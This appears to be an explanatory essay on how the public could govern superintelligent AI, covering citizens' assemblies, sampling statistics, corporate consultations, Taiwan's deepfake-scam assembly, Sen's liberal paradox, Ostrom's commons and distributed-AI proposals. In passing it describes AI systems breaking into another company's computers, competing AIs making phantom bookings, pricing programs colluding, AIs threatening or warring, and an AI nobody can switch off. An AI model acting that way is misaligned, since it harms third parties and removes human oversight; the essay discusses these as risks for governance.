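| AI models of individuals | People can correct their own model, if they check it | Could consider every question, but might misjudge what people want | Could include everyone, but errors may lean one way |

Elected legislators are the only people in the table the public can vote out, which gives them the best claim to make binding decisions. But *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, describes AI's complexity and pace as a serious challenge for legislators who aren't experts. Legislators can hire advisers, but they also have to think about donors and the next election.

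A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lot to mirror the population, who study a question and then recommend or decide. Because members aren't elected, they have no campaign to pay for, but nobody can punish them for a bad decision either. A member who lives on the coast can vote to flood a valley for a dam and never have to live with the result. Experts are the best judges of whether the dam will hold, but not of how much danger is acceptable.

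A small group of representatives would be unnecessary if each person had an AI model that had learned her views and could vote on her behalf thousands of times a day. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes research on a related idea, using AI to help people delegate their votes to others with similar views.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how accurate such models might be. In its experiment, an AI interviewed people for about 45 minutes about their lives and opinions, and a language model then predicted their views on workplace policies. It was right 82% of the time on average. Suppose 55% of a population supports a plan. If the models misread 18% of supporters and 18% of opponents, they would put support at about 53%, and the majority would still win. But if they made the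 same number of mistakes, all by taking supporters for opponents, they would put support at 37%.

Models from one company would probably make similar mistakes, and that company would in effect control everybody's vote. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize simulations that replace real participation with an algorithm's version of what citizens would say. Even an accurate model reflects only what someone thought when she was interviewed, so its output about what she would conclude after a week of arguing with her neighbours would be a guess.

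### How well 150 people resemble everyone

If a lottery picks 150 people from a population that is evenly split on a plan, the share of supporters in the sample will be within about 8 percentage points of 50% in 95% of draws, because 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/150) = 0.08. The size of the population doesn't appear in this formula, so a sample of 150 people can estimate the opinion of the whole world about as accurately as the opinion of one city.

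Small groups are a bigger problem. A group that makes up 1% of the population will be missing from a body of 150 about 22% of the time, since 0.99¹⁵⁰ is about 0.22. Larger bodies do better:

| Members chosen at random | Usual error | Chance of missing a group that is 1% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 points | 22% |
| 447 | 4.6 points | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 0.004% |

If a lottery chose 150 representatives from a million mainlanders and the thousand islanders whose wells would run dry, there would be about an 86% chance that no islander would be chosen. Organisers can reserve seats for such groups, but they then have to decide which groups deserve one, which is part of the question of who has standing. One islander among 150 can't win a vote on her own, but she can make sure the others know about the wells.

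The mathematics also holds only if everyone invited accepts. In practice most people decline, and those who accept may have more free time, more confidence or stronger opinions. Organisers usually correct for age, sex and region, but differences in willingness to take part are much harder to correct for.

An assembly may also stop resembling the public after several weekends of hearing evidence, and its members may support a plan that most people outside would reject. Defenders of assemblies reply that the members' support shows what everyone would think after the same study. That is a good reason to take the plan seriously, but, as with Kant's hypothetical consent, the people outside still haven't agreed to it.

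### Learning what people want from a sample

An opinion sample usually covers one question, but a superintelligence would face many, including some that no representative had considered. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, treats this as a machine learning problem, in which a program must use a limited number of examples to handle cases it hasn't seen.

In Qiu's model, someone repeatedly picks a random issue, with important issues more likely to come up, and records what a random person wants on it. A policy is a set of answers, one for every issue, such as a rule for what the weather AI should do under each possible forecast. For yes-or-no issues, Qiu's version of majority vote chooses the allowed policy that agrees with the recorded opinions most often. We ultimately care about the policy's population score, the chance that a random person would agree with it on a random issue.

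A policy can be more popular in a sample of representatives than among the public by luck. Suppose 100 plans each have the support of exactly half the population, and people's opinions on one plan are unrelated to their opinions on another. In a body of 150, the most popular plan would typically appear to have about 60% support. The more plans the body considers, the more likely it is to pick one that suits its members but not the public, a problem machine learning researchers call overfitting.

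Qiu applies a standard theorem about how large a sample has to be to prevent this. For yes-or-no issues, every allowed policy's score in the sample will be within ε of its population score, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of recorded opinions is at least

(*c*/ε²) × *V* × (log *V* + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here *c* is a constant, and *V*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the allowed policies are. It is the largest number of issues on which they can produce every combination of answers. If the region has 20 yes-or-no questions and may answer each one freely, *V* is 20. If the AI must follow one rule of the form "add rain whenever the forecast is below a certain level", *V* is only 1, because an AI that adds rain at one forecast must also add it at every drier forecast.

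The policy that scores highest in the sample is then within 2ε of the best policy available, since the sample may overstate the winner's score by up to ε and understate the best policy's score by up to ε. Qiu doesn't give a value for *c*, but a simpler standard bound for a fixed list of policies gives a rough idea of how many opinions are needed. To estimate every score to within 5 points with 95% confidence, about 1,200 opinions are enough for 10 policies, 2,100 for 1,000 and 3,500 for a million. Halving the error takes four times as many opinions.

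That guarantee supports letting a few thousand people speak for billions, but it weakens as the AI gets more freedom. If the AI could make a separate decision for every household on Earth, with no general rule connecting them, a few thousand opinions would provide very little information about most of those decisions. Representatives can therefore set general rules much more reliably than they can approve a very long list of exceptions.

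The guarantee also covers only average agreement, so a policy could score 95% and still ruin the valley on the issue that matters most to it. Whoever decides how important each issue is has a large influence on the result. Qiu also proves impossibility theorems like Arrow's for issues with three or more possible outcomes. With a large enough sample, a scoring rule such as the Borda count still finds a policy close to the best by that rule's own standard. But an assembly that perfectly mirrored the three regions that wanted different climates would have the same cycle of preferences as the regions.

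### What companies did with public input

In 2022, Meta ran one of the largest trials with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss harassment on Meta's virtual reality platform. Meta held two more of these Community Forums, on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024. In each, more than 1,000 people from several countries considered questions such as how open chatbots should be with users and what data they should keep.

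In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore recounts these trials and thinks they proved that deliberation can work on a large scale. She now wants Meta to turn its one-off pilots into a permanent institution. The pilots don't seem to have opened the company's ordinary rule-making to the public. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) cites reporting on Meta's internal AI guidelines as a reminder that the same small group of people often sets such rules behind closed doors. Siu is associate director of the Stanford lab that worked with Meta.

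In 2023 OpenAI funded 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop prototypes for asking the public about AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

### How AI constitutions are written

Anthropic's 2023 trial went further because it changed a model. Anthropic and its nonprofit partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and used them to write a constitution, a document that sets out the values and rules a model should follow. They then trained a version of Claude on it. According to TIME, this made the model slightly less biased without making it perform worse. Anthropic also took one of the public's principles, that answers should be considerate of people with disabilities and accessible to them, and added it to the rules for the version of Claude that people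 used.

That model is long out of date, and one principle is a small influence on a real decision. But in the trial, using a text based on public input did not make the model worse, which had been a practical worry.

In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question far more people, nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, within a week. The questions were mainly about how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. Anthropic didn't use this method to write Claude's next constitution, published in January 2026. Landemore reports that a small internal team wrote it, with input from a handful of outside experts and from Claude itself. Claude therefore had more influence on the text than almost any of the tens of millions of people who talk to it.

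An assembly could decide which rules should take priority when they conflict, and a small team could then draft the text, much as lawyers draft bills for a parliament. This would address the concern, which Anthropic could raise in its defence, that a constitution has to be coherent and a crowd might produce conflicting rules.

How companies write AI constitutions matters more as these documents become more effective. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, thinks they already work very well, and suggests a People's AI Constitution Council so the public can help write them. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, uses the word "constitution" more broadly. In her view, the systems through which people now read, remember and decide amount to a new constitution for American life, and a few private firms are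 writing it without citizens.

### Taiwan's assembly on scam advertising

Taiwan's government got more out of an assembly than any of these companies did. In 2024, scammers there were using deepfakes in online advertisements. Audrey Tang, then the minister of digital affairs, didn't want to respond with censorship, so the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do. Tang says thousands of people volunteered, and the organisers chose a statistically representative group of 447.

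The members met online in groups of ten. AI helped run the discussions, but an idea went forward only if its supporters convinced the rest of their group. A Taiwanese language model called TAIDE then combined the groups' proposals into one package. According to Tang, 85% of the members agreed with it and the other 15% said they could live with it. Legislators from several parties supported it. Advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year.

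These figures come from the minister whose government convened the assembly, and we can't know what would have happened in Taiwan without it. The fall in advertisements suggests that the measures worked, but a ministry might have thought of them by itself. The assembly's contribution may have been more political, since legislators who were nervous about regulating speech could point to 447 ordinary people who had discussed the new rules and accepted them.

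Scams are also an easy subject, because almost everyone in the assembly wanted fewer of them and the members disagreed only about means. People on the plain and in the valley disagree about the goal itself, which is how much rain should fall. Taiwan's later assemblies may be a harder test. Tang says the ministry now holds one for each category of AI risk and seeks out people harmed by that kind of AI. This gives more influence to those with the most at stake, but the members no longer resemble the whole public.

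### When people lose

Even the best discussion about rainfall will leave somebody with less than they wanted, but AI might help groups find whatever agreement there is. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind published experiments with the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a divisive question, and a language model drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would support. The members criticised the draft and the model revised it. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their groups were less divided afterwards. Newer models can do this much better, but nobody in the experiments had to live under the statements they approved.

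Fulay and colleagues studied what political scientists call losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. They recruited 181 American workers online and asked them to vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and a strong preference for hiring domestically. An AI interviewed about half of them beforehand. Separately, about half saw a chart of other participants' predicted opinions and could listen to recordings of them talking about their lives. Everyone then learned that the decision had gone against them.

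People who saw the chart trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 76% of those who hadn't seen it. Their understanding of how the decision was made rose by a similar amount. The effect on their willingness to comply was about half as large and less certain. The chart had no clear effect on whether they supported the policies, so they seem to have accepted losing without changing their minds.

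The interview made people feel more heard, but the chart increased trust less among people who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who were more personally involved in the process reacted worse to losing. If that is right, asking people for their life stories and then overruling them could backfire.

The most worrying part of the experiment is that the researchers made everyone lose by fixing the outcomes in advance. They also chose which opinions each person saw, so that the chart matched the result. Someone who wanted a higher minimum wage, for example, saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. One participant who hadn't seen the chart correctly complained that the process was "rigged". Those who had seen it trusted the result more, although the process was just as rigged for them.

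This was a reasonable way to run an experiment, but a dishonest organiser could use the same chart to get people to accept a decision that was made unfairly. Trust in a process is good evidence of legitimacy only if people can find out how it really worked. The participants also had little to lose, since no one's wages or home depended on the result.

### A plan for the whole world

Landemore published her plan in August 2026, after more than 200 economists and AI researchers had called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI. She objected that their statement left out everyone else. With a few years to spare, she would prefer meetings in person in as many countries as possible, followed by a global citizens' assembly. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, had already made the case for choosing people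 by lot to govern AI. Because there may not be time for this, she now proposes three tiers that would start at different speeds:

1. Within months, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people all over the world what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into a short draft constitution, with separate results for regions that disagree.
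2. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, in real time and with AI facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, preferably convened by the United Nations, could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The chatbot consultation is attractive because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach roughly a billion people a month, and no government or broadcaster has ever been able to hold a two-way conversation with so many. But a biased sample stays biased however large it is. Suppose 60% of a billion chatbot users want faster AI development, but only 40% of the other seven billion people do. The consultation would show 60% support, when the true figure is 42.5%. A random group of 150 people would usually come much closer to the true figure.

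Landemore accepts that a draft from an unrepresentative part of humanity would have limited legitimacy. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. That is a fair point about documents that people can amend, but it is less reassuring if a superintelligence starts acting on the first draft, because some of its actions might be irreversible. Everyone else would also have to argue against an existing text, which would give its drafters an advantage even if nobody planned it.

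In September, Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a citizens' assembly on how fast AI should advance. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both the leading AI companies and national governments. One reason they give is that rivals won't slow down without a witness they all trust. The August plan had relied on those companies to ask the first questions, so the September proposal protects much better against their influence. But the assembly would also be harder to set up without the companies' users or the governments' money.

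*Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes a global assembly that organisers were already setting up, with climate as its initial focus. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of choosing people by lot, reports that about 2,000 randomly selected Europeans have taken part in ten panels organised by EU institutions. But even a large global assembly would have few seats for the world's population. In a purely random body of 1,000, a country of eight million people could expect one seat and would have none 37% of the time. As Tang admits, most people would never receive an invitation, so they would need other ways to take part.

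### What happens to the recommendations

Governments often ignore citizens' assemblies. In France, 150 citizens spent months on a Citizens' Convention for Climate, and President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals unfiltered. He then rejected three outright, and his government weakened many others. Companies can ignore advice even more easily. Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam studied online participation in the United States and Singapore. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, they found that it can attract plenty of activity without giving people real influence, unless institutions commit to using it.

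Ireland has put some recommendations from its small citizens' assemblies to a public vote. In 2017 an assembly recommended legalising abortion, and about two-thirds of voters agreed the next year. In 2024 voters rejected two constitutional changes based on a later assembly's recommendations, although the government had altered the wording. The referendums gave both results an authority that the assemblies alone couldn't have provided.

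An assembly's decisions should not be binding automatically, because its members don't answer to anyone. A legislature could instead be required to accept each recommendation, vote on it, or explain publicly by a fixed date why it had refused. Companies could make the same promise about their AI constitutions. The assembly would then supply a considered view that resembles the public's, while legislators, whom voters can remove, would take responsibility for the decision. No such legislature exists for the whole world, and this is the weakest point of any global plan. Landemore expects her constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court enforces the declaration, but campaigners cite it and governments damage their reputations by violating it. She concedes that many signatories violate it daily.

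### Who runs the meeting

The organisers of an assembly can influence it without interfering with the lottery that selects its members, because they write the question, choose the experts and decide what counts as off topic. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compares five differently worded polls in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly has an advantage over a poll because its members can object to the wording. They need the right to rewrite the question, call their own witnesses and reject the whole project.

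Choosing representatives by lottery makes corruption harder at first, because nobody knows in advance whom to bribe. But once the organisers announce the names, 150 people are much easier to lobby than a whole population.

The organisers may also control the AI that summarises what people said. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 leading models with the results of the World Values Survey. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed, and some models were more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth. Such a model might subtly shift the world's answers towards those values when summarising them. Even a neutral model, if asked for the ten main themes in a million replies, might leave out uncommon concerns such as ice storms.

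Landemore suggests using several models that argue with one another, so that people can see which positions the models considered and abandoned. But a few companies would still own all the models. A simpler safeguard is to publish the original replies, with names removed, and let people check the summary against a random sample. If the summary ignored a concern that appeared in 2% of the replies, someone who read 150 replies at random would have a 95% chance of finding it.

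### What to ask an assembly

An assembly is best at questions of value, where ordinary people know as much as anyone. How much risk to accept is one such question. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. Altman may be right, but his technical expertise doesn't settle the question. The French convention also dealt with a question of value, since it started from a target for cutting emissions and had to find fair ways of meeting it.

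Emergencies need a different arrangement, because 150 people can't gather quickly enough to decide what to do in a storm. An assembly could meet in a dry season and decide what the dam's operators may do in the next flood. It might allow them to flood empty fields without asking anybody, forbid them to flood houses until everyone has left, and end their extra powers after three days. The operators could then act within minutes, under limits that the public helped set. Afterwards, another assembly, preferably with different members, could check the records and judge whether the operators had kept to those limits.

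Working out what went wrong is a job for specialists. If the dam's gates opened two hours late, engineers need to find the fault quickly, and a hundred and fifty amateurs would slow them down. The same is true when an AI breaks into another company's computers. Sharing the details with a large group might also help somebody repeat the attack. An assembly reviewing the incident later could rely on reports from two technical teams independent of the company, and ask them to explain where they disagreed.

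Facts and values are hard to separate completely. Engineers who call a dam "safe" have already made part of the assembly's decision. They should instead report the chance that the dam will fail and let the members decide whether that risk is low enough.

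## Which choices should be left to individuals, to local communities or to later generations?

Even the best-run assembly makes one decision for everybody. That may be unavoidable for rainfall, but a superintelligence would also affect many matters that people could decide separately, or that their grandchildren could settle better. When fewer questions need a common answer, fewer people have to live with one they voted against.

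### What a majority may not decide

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley imagines a town that votes on everything anyone builds. Four-fifths of its people are Catholic and a tenth are Muslim, and the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque. They would probably lose the vote. Masley calls this homogenising democracy, because the majority imposes its idea of a good life on everyone. In the pluralist democracy he prefers, people with very different beliefs control how they are governed but can't force one another into a single religion or morality.

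Rights protect minorities by exempting some choices from majority vote. This protection matters even more if an AI makes decisions by adding up how much people care. Suppose reading a certain book is worth 10 units to a woman, and each of eight billion strangers disapproves by two billionths of a unit. Their disapproval adds up to 16 units, so an AI that maximised the total would take the book away, although nobody except the woman would notice the difference.

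Masley applies the same reasoning to AI products. If a quarter of people like a chatbot, half hate it and the rest don't care, he thinks banning it would be obviously wrong. But he would let voters decide whether their neighbours may own nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AI's larger dangers may justify unusual public intervention. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that democratising AI requires democratic governance, which they consider particularly valuable for decisions that affect society as a whole. The two positions are compatible if people can agree which effects are large enough to count. Masley suspects that opponents of data centres often exaggerate the harm to neighbours in order to control behaviour they dislike, though a harm such as a flooded house is much harder to dismiss.

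### Prude, Lewd and one book

Leaving even a few private choices to individuals can conflict with what everyone prefers, as Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that several countries once banned as obscene.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
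| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather suffer through the book than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more.

Suppose Lewd and Prude may each decide what they themselves read. Lewd prefers reading the book to leaving it unread, so society must rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Prude prefers leaving it unread to reading it, so society must rank "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". Lewd therefore gets the book. But both would rather Prude read it than Lewd. If society also respects that shared preference, its ranking forms a cycle.

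Sen proved that no rule can do all three of these things: work for every possible set of preferences, follow any preference that everyone shares, and give at least two people the final say over one private choice each. The proof doesn't use Arrow's independence condition, so giving up that condition, as most specialists would, doesn't avoid the conflict.

One reply is that people can trade their rights. Gibbard suggested in 1974 that Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promised not to. Both would prefer that outcome, and nobody would have violated anyone's rights. But once Prude has the book, he would rather leave it closed, so somebody would have to watch him read. A superintelligence could enforce millions of such contracts, though people would lose a great deal of privacy.

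Another reply is that the problem lies in people's preferences. Julian Blau proved in 1975 that the paradox arises only when people have "nosy" preferences about other people's private choices. Society could ignore those preferences, and Sen thought that liberty might ultimately depend on people learning to respect one another's personal choices. This works well for books but doesn't help with rain, because a valley resident who objects to the farmers' plans for more of it isn't being nosy.

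Hillinger and Lapham argued that liberalism favours free choice only where the choice doesn't affect other people's welfare. Sen (1971) replied that this would protect a person's freedom only as long as nobody minded. He called the principle an "empty box" that would offer nothing to minorities or to anyone who wanted privacy.

The best reply is probably to use unanimity to choose a system of rights, and then let people exercise those rights even when everyone dislikes a particular result. Prude and Lewd might both prefer this to an authority that could assign them books. It means accepting Sen's theorem and no longer requiring society to follow every unanimous preference, because an AI that did so would make Prude read a book he would rather leave alone.

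Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (List 2004) shows that this kind of freedom is formally very similar to Sen's and leads to a version of the same paradox.

### The lowest level that can do the job

Many choices are too large for one person but don't concern the whole planet. Under the principle of subsidiarity, the lowest level that can do the job should decide. A village may be able to build a dyke alone, but if the dyke pushes the flood into the next village, both villages should decide together. The right level is usually the smallest one that includes nearly everyone affected, as in Goodin's tiers of government.

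In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a pasture or a fishery will inevitably ruin it, because each user ignores the costs to the others. He saw only two remedies, state control and private ownership. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career showing that users often find a third. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) compares grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Russia had put its herders into state collectives, and about three-quarters of its pasture had deteriorated. China had tried collectives and then divided the land among households, and more than a third of its pasture had deteriorated. Mongolia had let herders keep their traditional shared system of moving between seasonal pastures, and about a tenth had deteriorated. The countries differ in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that the property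 system made the difference.

Irrigation in Nepal provides better evidence. Researchers compared 97 systems that farmers had built from mud, stone and trees with 21 government systems built from concrete and steel. At the far end of the canals, where water is hardest to get, farmers with their own systems grew the equivalent of 2.37 full crops a year, against 1.82 on government systems. Government systems still did worse after the researchers allowed for differences such as size and slope. In one district, a modern system called Chiregad replaced five that farmers had built, and it never reliably supplied more than two of the villages. Its designers had studied the engineering but not the farmers' rules for sharing water.

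Ostrom and colleagues found that when outsiders impose rules on resource users without consulting them, the users may treat evading the rules as a game. A superintelligence would probably study the rules too, but even if it designed perfect ones, it might get less cooperation than farmers get from rules they made themselves.

### Which conditions a planet-wide AI would break

Life Itself's *Elinor Ostrom's 8 Principles for Managing a Commons* lists the conditions that Ostrom associated with success. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, they are usually absent where shared management has failed. A planet-wide AI would break several of them:

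| Condition | In a village irrigation system | With a planet-wide AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows whose fields get water | Broken, since everyone is inside and nobody can leave |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Farmers adapt the rules to their soil and slopes | Broken where one setting must suit every place |
| Users can change the rules | Farmers meet and vote | Broken unless billions of people get a real say |
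| Users monitor one another | Neighbours see who opens a gate | Broken if people can't follow what the AI does |
| Penalties that grow with repeated offences | A small fine, then a larger one | Broken if nobody can penalise the AI or its operator |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A village meeting | Possible, with a judge independent of the AI |
| Outside authorities respect the users' rules | The state leaves the village alone | Only for as long as the AI's controller allows it |
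| Several levels, from local to overall | Canal, village and river committees | Possible |

The monitoring problem is the most serious. Farmers along a canal are roughly equal in power and can watch one another, but residents couldn't watch a superintelligence in the same way. Ostrom also studied cases where many people each took too much, whereas a weather AI raises Weitzman's free driver problem. Her evidence therefore gives good reason to keep local matters local, but little guidance on controlling the AI.

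Ostrom and colleagues were cautious about applying local lessons to the whole planet. Treaties need each government's agreement, which encourages governments to hold out, as any unanimity rule does. People who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere, but at the global level there is "no place to move".

Separate local systems make it much less likely that every region fails. If ten regions each write their own water rules, and each has an independent 10% chance of ruining its supply, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they share one set of rules with the same chance of failure, it is 10%. With separate systems, a region that fails can also copy one that succeeded.

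### An AI for everyone

If there were more than one AI, perhaps people would not need to make a single decision for everyone. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, uses "democratising AI" to mean giving many people access to it. He distinguishes this from putting a democratic government in charge of one AI or letting people vote on what that AI does, because under either arrangement a majority could force everyone to live as it wished. Nasi (2026), in *When is AI democratic?*, similarly calls AI democratic when it helps redistribute power instead of centralising it.

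The obvious difficulty is that somebody has to build a superintelligence and then choose to give it away. Dickens sketches a gradual way around this:

1. Give everyone an AI assistant that is capable but not superintelligent.
2. Improve it only slightly, so that the new model couldn't defeat all the old ones together.
3. Give everyone the new model, and repeat.

A developer that kept a new model to itself would then risk a conflict it couldn't win against the rest of the world. Dickens gives this plan perhaps a 1 to 10% chance of working and would much rather pause AI development.

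The plan is even more fragile if developers can copy their models. If the strengths of different AIs add up, a million old assistants could match one new model a million times as strong as each of them. But if the developer had enough computers to run 100,000 copies of the new model, the assistants could match them only if each copy was at most ten times as strong as an assistant. So somebody would have to limit the developer's computers as well as its models. The plan would need a binding international agreement, monitoring of chips and a way to shut down anyone who broke the rules, as Dickens recognises, and a pause would need much the same things.

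He raises two further objections. The first is that liberal rights protect only those who have them. Factory-farmed chickens won't get their own superintelligent assistants, and digital minds might not either. This is true, but a democratic government in charge of one AI wouldn't automatically help chickens either, since they can't vote. The second objection is a stronger reason to prefer a single AI. Many superintelligent agents with different goals could go to war, take revenge, or threaten torture to get their way, and might carry out the threats.

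Separate AIs could also do great damage without any hostility. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco when competing AIs make phantom restaurant bookings to keep tables available for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match the apparent demand. Every AI does its job, yet hundreds of people go without dinner while tables stand empty in fully booked restaurants. Pricing programs have already done something similar by learning to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

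Farmers with their own weather AIs could fall into the same trap. If each AI made clouds drop their rain before reaching the neighbour's land, the farmers would all spend money competing, and the plain might get no more rain than before. Trivedi and colleagues warn that a bad pattern can be very costly to escape once people have built their habits and equipment around it. The farmers could agree on limits, but that would be a collective decision.

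### Separate territories

Territories could also have separate rules, so that one could let an AI run its schools while another banned AI altogether. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought people were too different for any one community to be ideal for everyone, as Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains. In his "framework for utopia", people form whatever communities they like, including strict ones, but nobody may impose a community on others. According to Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the state's only tasks are to prevent communities from attacking one another and to protect each person's right to leave.

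Nozick's framework, which lets people live in different kinds of communities and leave them, would preserve far more variety than a worldwide vote on how to live. But the right to leave does little for someone who can't afford to move, or for a child who never chose the community. Thousand Nations' *The framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) adds that real communities affect one another and need some way to settle disputes. If each community had a superintelligence, the body that settled their disputes would have to be strong enough to restrain them all, which is much more power than Nozick meant his minimal state to have.

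Nozick's own principles wouldn't let people on the plain treat their rain as a private matter, because flooding somebody's house is clearly interference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he later wrote that a society may compel people only to respect one another's negative rights, which are rights against interference.

In the climate example, some choices can be divided and others can't:

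| Choice | Who could decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor temperature, crops, using an AI assistant | Each household | Neighbours hardly notice |
| Street trees and public cooling centres | Each town | Nearly all the effects stay in the town |
| Dykes and releases from dams | Everyone along the river | Protecting one bank can flood the other |
| Rainfall | The region and its neighbours | Rain that falls here can't fall there |
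| The planet's temperature | Everyone | There is only one |

Local choices can still make the shared ones easier. If the valley raises its houses and the city digs larger reservoirs, the two have less reason to fight about rain. The AI could also provide wet springs and dry autumns if the farmers need rain in spring and the valley floods in autumn.

### Trading between value systems

People with different moral views can sometimes bargain with each other. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of Annie, who cares a lot about recycling, and Bob, who cares a lot about litter. If Annie stops littering in return for Bob starting to recycle, both think the world has improved.

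Such trades work best when people want different things. Suppose one group in the region values wild mountain forest and another values farming on the plain. Splitting both areas equally would give each group about half of what it wants, while giving the first group the mountains and the second the plain would satisfy both almost completely. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply this to whole galaxies, where a majority could fill the Milky Way with its idea of a good society and leave the rest to a minority with more unusual values. They also describe "hybrid goods", such as a society that is both very happy and very wise, which could satisfy people who care about only one of the two. But groups that want to use the same thing in incompatible ways have less to gain from trade, even if their values seem similar. For example, two religions might want the same hill for temples to different gods.

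Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a superintelligence to make these bargains much easier, because it could find mutually beneficial deals and enforce them. Their main worry is threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he pays her. Whether or not Bob pays, he may think the world would have been better without Alice. They conclude that preventing such threats is worth considerable sacrifices. They also warn that trade may fail if only a few people hold power, or if a majority bans things that a minority values highly. The risk of such bans is another reason not to decide some choices by majority vote.

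### Choices nobody can undo

Later generations can change the rainfall target, but they can't bring back an extinct species or take power back from an AI that nobody can switch off. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, another essay in the same series argues that people this century will be able to predictably influence the value of the far future.

When a choice is irreversible, it can be better to wait and learn more first. Suppose an AI could permanently divert the region's river, with a 60% chance of gaining 100 units of well-being and a 40% chance of losing 100. Diverting it now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 units on average. Suppose also that ten years of study would show whether the diversion would produce the gain or the loss, but the delay would reduce the gain from 100 units to 90. The region would divert the river only if the study predicted a gain,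 so waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 units on average. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the gain by less than about 67 units.

A reversible trial could be slightly better still. If the region could divert the river for ten years and, if the plan turned out badly, put it back at a total loss of 10 units, the trial would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56 units. Both calculations assume that people will learn the answer. If they learned nothing from the study, they would only lose time.

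There are several ways to leave room for later choices, but each has a cost, and each can itself produce lock-in:

| Approach | Cost of delay | How it can cause lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Everyone goes without the benefits | Somebody else acts first, or the damage becomes permanent |
| Decide now, with an expiry date | Small | People come to depend on the decision |
| Require more votes for irreversible steps | Possibly endless | A minority can preserve a bad status quo |
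| Reflect for a long time before any final choice | Small if people can still use reversible benefits | Whoever enforces the wait may keep power |

Waiting is most useful when people can say what they hope to learn and when they expect to learn it. But natural changes continue during the delay, and competitors keep acting. If the glacier that feeds a region's river is melting, arguing for thirty years about whether to save it has the same result as deciding to lose it. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar outcome for all of humanity, in which nobody ever chooses the long-term future and evolutionary forces shape it instead.

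An expiry date keeps a decision from lasting just because nobody repealed it. The operators' permission to change the weather could end after ten years unless the region renewed it. But farmers would plant crops and families would build houses suited to the new climate, so ending the permission might be very painful. If a sunshade were offsetting a degree of warming, much of that warming could return within about a decade of the sunshade being turned off. The permission would need to include a plan for phasing out the intervention gradually.

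Expiry dates are better suited to powers than to protections. If the ban on taking away a community's drinking water needed renewal every ten years, and each renewal had a 95% chance of success, the ban would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten renewals. It would be safer to make the ban permanent and let the operators' powers expire.

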